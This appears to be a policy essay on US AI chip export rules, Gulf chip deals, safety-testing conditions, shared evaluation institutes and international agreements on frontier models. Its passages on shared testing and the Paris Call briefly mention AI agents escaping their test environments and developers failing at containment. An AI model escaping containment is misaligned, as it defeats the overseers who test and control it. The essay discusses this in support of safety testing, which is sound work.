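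In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips around the world. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), eighteen close allies could buy freely. Ordinary buyers in most other countries could import a combined total of up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips per country, and a vetted national company could apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years. A government could double the 50,000 cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

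The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, promised chips to buyers that accepted "safety and security mitigations" (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The measures it described were secure storage for model weights and precautions against the diversion of chips. A government could earn more chips by cooperating on clean energy, but not by checking whether its national model could help someone make a pathogen. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries. That would have limited training elsewhere without making it safer.

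Even with tests added, the rule would have left large gaps. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence, and at the speed DeepSeek achieved, 1,700 H100s could pre-train a model of V3's size in about two months. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, including some that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology, but it exempted open-weight models. A developer outside the allied countries might therefore have needed permission to share a closed model with a foreign partner, but not to publish its weights openly.

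The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It drafted a replacement early in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a fast approval process. Medium-sized buyers would have had to disclose their business activities and perhaps admit American inspectors, while the largest would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026). Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an official described the discussions as preliminary. Inspections would at least have given officials access to large foreign data centres, although inspectors who can count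 chips would need different skills to test a model.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

The US government has instead negotiated with large buyers one at a time. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, the Saudi company behind ALLaM, to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. The Commerce Department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance, but its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list the requirements. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called them a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish them.

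The terms also required the Emirates to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own, according to Tom's Hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China. The unpublished terms could include tests for dangerous capabilities, but none of these accounts mentions any.

These sales were large enough to justify asking the buyers for safety commitments. If each chip peaks at about 2.3 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and runs at the 35 per cent utilisation DeepSeek achieved, 35,000 chips could do the computation for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about a day and a half, and for Grok 4's training run in about seven months. Few governments outside the two leading powers have had so much capacity within reach. The United States had its strongest bargaining position before the chips shipped.

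### The November 2026 rule

Current American policy is mostly about China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished the diffusion rule and added the new licences for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries. Morrison Foerster notes that it also removed the control on model weights. Its main new provision requires exporters to have a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

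The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, almost exactly the number that could pre-train a model of V3's size in five months. The American government has therefore set the threshold close to the scale at which serious training begins, and it expects data centres to investigate their customers. But the new control depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Kazakh company could rent the same cluster without having to say how it would test its model.

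The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or coordinate cyber-espionage. Evaluators can test models for both capabilities, but American export policy does not require such tests. Its closest equivalent is a January 2026 rule on sales to China, which requires an independent laboratory to test the chips in every shipment to confirm that they match the licence application.

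A real safety condition could simply require any developer using a licensed cluster above the 750-chip line to run an agreed set of dangerous-capability tests and show the results to an approved tester before releasing a model. The recipient state would have to choose a tester and give it access. Washington could not take the chips back if the developer did not comply, but chips age quickly, so most buyers will soon want another licence, which Washington could refuse.

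Enforcement would still be difficult, because a government that cannot always establish who owns the chips in its country will struggle to check what people train on them. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may have bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after the US government stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

A reward might be easier to manage. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited American consortia to propose "full-stack" export packages of hardware, models, security and applications. Approved consortia may get government credit and priority in licence reviews (Kim, 2026, *US to Seek 'Full-Stack' AI Export Package Proposals From April 1*). The department could include a testing service in every package that supports training.

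### Whether Chinese chips could replace American ones

A country that dislikes American conditions might turn to Huawei, but China has few chips to spare. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

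Chip quality is less of an obstacle than it was. DeepSeek says it already serves substantial live traffic for one of its models on Huawei's Ascend 950, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is evidence about running a model, which is easier than training one, but the engineers who write software for running models on these chips are also solving some of the problems of training on them.

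China could not easily supply South Korea's planned 10,000-chip frontier cluster, but it could supply several 1,000-chip clusters to governments it wanted to please. Safety conditions on American chips would therefore have the most influence over the largest programmes. If those conditions became burdensome, small programmes, which are also the least likely to have their own testers, would be the first to switch to Chinese chips.

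### Guaranteed access in return for safety commitments

The United States could also offer its best models. Stanford's workshop memo describes a bargain in which a country gets assured access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. The country could promise, for example, to test its own models before release, protect their weights and report accidents. Its power companies might then get the version of Mythos that only vetted partners can use.

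The memo suggests that even if "good enough" AI can meet many of a country's goals, the country may want frontier models for a few purposes. Finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid is one example. A government that could count on access to such models would have less reason to train a costly imitation.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes the contracts such a country would need. Its government would sign framework agreements with several American developers, covering its own use and setting terms for private companies. Competition between suppliers would protect the country from price rises. Shortages are harder to prevent because a country cannot stockpile AI computing as it can oil, but it could spread its contracts across data centres in different places. Leicht recommends preparing for a complete cut-off with secure domestic computing for national security and a weaker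 model from a close ally as a reserve.

None of this binds the American government. After the June directive, foreign governments have good reason to doubt a developer's guarantee if the Commerce Department can override it at short notice. Such doubts predate the directive. In February, Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) said that many countries were already building AI as a hedge against Washington changing the rules. Even Britain's technology agreement with the United States, which Leicht considers close to the right design, has stalled.

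Governments may also fear that a safety agreement will attract unrelated demands. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. According to the draft, which Reuters obtained in August, a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while signing Pax Silica. The State Department may never have sent the letter, but its wording could also cover a testing institute that European and Asian countries set up for themselves.

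The bargain is also easiest for countries with something to trade. Stanford's memo gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples and warns that such leverage may work only once before American companies find another source. Laos or Senegal would have much less to offer, though either might need more help with testing.

Enforcing a country's commitments is also a problem, because the obvious penalty for breaking them, withdrawing the model, would confirm every other customer's fear of being cut off. A better agreement would state the grounds for suspension in advance, give several months' notice except in an emergency, and let hospitals and network defenders keep their access during a dispute. Even then, the offer would lose value quickly, because all the United States can really sell is earlier access. Within about five months of the directive, anyone could download a model that matched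 Mythos 5 on several of AISI's tests.

### Shared testing

A small state could get help with testing without a broad international agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national evaluation and the skilled staff it requires would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with single-digit millions for fine-tuning a national model. Testing alone would cost less, because their estimate also covers people who adapt and operate AI systems, but few finance ministers will spend more on testing a model than on fine-tuning it.

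Countries could reduce the cost of a safety institute by sharing one. If an institute cost $30 million a year and ten countries split the cost equally, each would pay $3 million a year, which is less than South Africa's one-off grant for its university computing centre. The EU's AI Office already serves 27 countries, including Spain. Singapore's institute would be a natural host for Southeast Asia, where several governments have new model projects but no one to test the models.

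Some of what an institute needs is nearly free. Britain's AISI has published its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Computing is also cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated company network with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a hundred would cost $4,600. Most of the money would go on a secure place to run the tests and on people who can tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or to poor prompting by the tester. Even OpenAI got containment wrong, and a shared facility would spare each small programme from having to build its own.

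A country can reduce the work further by choosing a base model that an experienced institute has already examined, much as countries new to nuclear power prefer a reactor that another regulator has licensed. Its own testers could then concentrate on what had changed, checking whether fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals and whether unusual training data, such as a government's pathogen research, had given it new abilities. A university department can do the refusal check, as the Seoul researchers showed.

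Joint evaluations can also be quick. AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch as a service and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Two weeks of outside testing before release would be a tolerable delay for a national programme. That would be better suited to a cyber test than a biological one, which can need scarce specialists.

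Staff exchanges would address the shortage of trained evaluators, which software cannot. An evaluator from India or Kenya could spend a year or two at AISI and return to train others. Ten places would cost $3.5 million a year if each paid $350,000, the salary of an early-career researcher at a leading American laboratory, but public institutes usually pay far less. AI companies might hire the trainees before they go home. A donor would also need to help pay their salaries after they return, since foreign-supported safety work in pathogen laboratories has depended on continued funding.

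Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, makes a political case for such work that may persuade governments more than warnings about catastrophe. Belli, of the FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, lists safety frameworks as one of eight components of AI sovereignty. On this view, a country that cannot judge a model's safety has to rely on foreign assessments. Belli wants countries to pool computing and research, with development banks helping to set standards and coordinate resources, but admits that cooperation between unequal partners is hard to sustain.

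A regional institute can tell a minister that a model is dangerous, but only the minister's government can block its release. The simplest way for a government to enforce testing is to attach safety conditions to money it is already spending. India's mission could withhold the last tenth of a computing subsidy until a developer passed an agreed test, and South Korea could add a pass-or-fail safety requirement to its contest. Both governments would be tempted to approve a prestigious model without proper scrutiny. A development bank that paid for a cluster would have less pride at stake and could set similar conditions, as such banks already require environmental assessments before they lend for dams.

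### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

International rules could spare countries from negotiating these terms one by one. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

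The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence matters a lot for national programmes because American and Chinese companies supply most of the base models and chips. A government could also sign without changing anything, since it would decide for itself when testing was appropriate. The shared alerts may prove more useful, because a small programme that learned within days how another developer's agents had escaped could check its own test environment for the same fault.

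Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN can speak for countries that the Paris signatories cannot, including those that buy from both superpowers. But a year is very short. Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA did not begin work until 1957, even with the support of the United States and the Soviet Union.

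Countries are also joining groups smaller than the UN. China's organisation had 29 founding members when it launched in July. Pax Silica, whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU, already covers AI models as well as chips and minerals. A testing agreement among Pax Silica members would cover some of the most capable national programmes without waiting for the UN, but it would leave out India's neighbours and most of Africa.

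### Non-proliferation or adaptation

All these schemes leave open whether governments should try to keep dangerous abilities from spreading or prepare for their arrival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states should try to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as states have tried to do with nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their weights against theft, and models would have strong safeguards against misuse.

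Chips suit this kind of control because they are physical, scarce and hard to make. The proposal targets people who would use AI for mass harm, so it does not imply that India or Switzerland should stop training models. Even imperfect controls might delay an attack, and a year's delay could save many lives if the attack used a pathogen that nobody can yet treat.

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, argues against containment in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). As training gets cheaper, a government trying to contain an ability has to watch more and more people, until the controls become both intrusive and ineffective. Toner prefers to use "adaptation buffers", her term for the periods between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads to everyone else. In that time, defenders can repair software, improve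 screening of synthetic DNA orders and prepare emergency services.

The decline in the compute needed for training supports Toner's main point. Training a model of V3's size at DeepSeek's speed takes about 740 H100s for five months. If the compute required for the same ability fell by a factor of three each year, 27 H100s would be enough after three years. If it fell by a factor of ten each year, one would be enough. No government can license every purchase of 27 chips. Software is even harder to contain. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that in the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but it spread anyway through academic papers and open-source code, and the government had largely given up by 2000.

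The short buffers are a difficulty for Toner's approach. Open-weight models have recently trailed frontier models in hacking ability by four to seven months. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, but a poor hospital may not install the fix, and a legislature will rarely pass a law. The buffer also ends when the fastest developer willing to publish its model's weights catches up. That developer is currently Chinese, so slowing down a programme in India or Kazakhstan would not lengthen the buffer.

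The two approaches conflict more over old abilities than over the newest ones. Protecting a frontier model's weights and limiting its early use to defenders is a form of non-proliferation, and it also creates the buffer. It would be a mistake to keep extending these controls to abilities that have already spread. Governments also need to share early access more widely. The first partners to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, so foreign network defenders lost some of the time the restriction was meant to give them. Guaranteeing those defenders access may be the best use of the bargain in Stanford's memo.

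### Whether denial creates more developers

The history of satellite navigation suggests that restricting a technology can encourage others to build it. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe fund its own system, Galileo, and to push Russia and China to invest in theirs, GLONASS and BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. EU governments still approved Galileo's development in 2002, two years after the degradation of the GPS signal ended.

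The precedent is weaker for rivals than for allies. The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellites in 1982 for its own armed forces and was unlikely to rely on an American signal under any terms. Europe feared being denied access, but it also wanted work for its space industry and a system under civilian control. Fear of being denied access is likewise only one of several motives in AI. South Korea's officials attributed their frontier project to the abilities of Mythos, and work on Europe's from-scratch models began while Llama and Qwen were freely available.

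Cutting off a country's access to a model gives it a new reason to train its own and leaves it just as able to do so, while cutting off chips gives it the same reason but removes much of its ability, at least until Huawei can supply them. Washington now offers most of its allies roughly the combination of unreliable model access and fairly reliable chip sales, which is likely to lead to more independent training. Leicht reaches a similar conclusion about export policy, arguing that countries that do not get a tolerable offer may pursue their own models even when these are bound to fail.

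Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, eventually matched GPS because a navigation system can be finished. Frontier AI models keep improving, so denying states access to them will tend to produce several second-rate developers instead of one equal rival. That may be worse for safety, since each developer has to learn for itself how to contain its models.

American officials first lobbied against Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. When that failed, they negotiated, and in 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their civilian signals compatible and keep their military ones separate. An agreement on how to test and contain national models could likewise start from the assumption that the programmes will go ahead.

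### Kicking away the ladder

Many governments will see any such proposal as an attempt to hold them back. The German economist Friedrich List complained in 1841 that Britain had built its industry behind tariffs and then recommended free trade to everyone else. He compared this to a climber who reaches the top and kicks away the ladder. The Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang made the same argument in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), with evidence that Britain, the United States and most other rich countries had protected and subsidised their young industries. Douglas Irwin, an American historian of trade, replied that these countries might have grown rich despite their tariffs.

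Chang also applied the argument to institutions, where it is more awkward for advocates of safety rules. Britain in 1820 was somewhat richer than India in the early 1990s, yet it had no central bank in the modern sense, no professional civil service and almost no labour regulation. Rich countries now expect poor ones to have institutions that they themselves acquired at a much later stage of development. The same is true of AI, since American companies trained and released their early language models before any public body existed to test them.

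The objection is strong against the diffusion rule, whose stated purpose was to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries. It is weaker against help with testing, which doesn't limit the size of the models a country may train. The harm from a dangerous model can also spread further than the harm from Britain's lack of factory laws, which fell mostly on British workers. A model that one country publishes can hurt people in all the others, who had no say in the decision.

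Tests can still turn into a barrier. A rich country could keep raising the standard, charge heavily for testing or pass a developer's secrets to its competitors. Poorer governments would have good reason to insist that donors pay, that a regional institute they choose runs the tests, and that the results stay confidential unless there is a serious danger. They could also insist that OpenAI and Google take the same tests, since those companies would find it hard to argue after the attack on Hugging Face that only newcomers need them.
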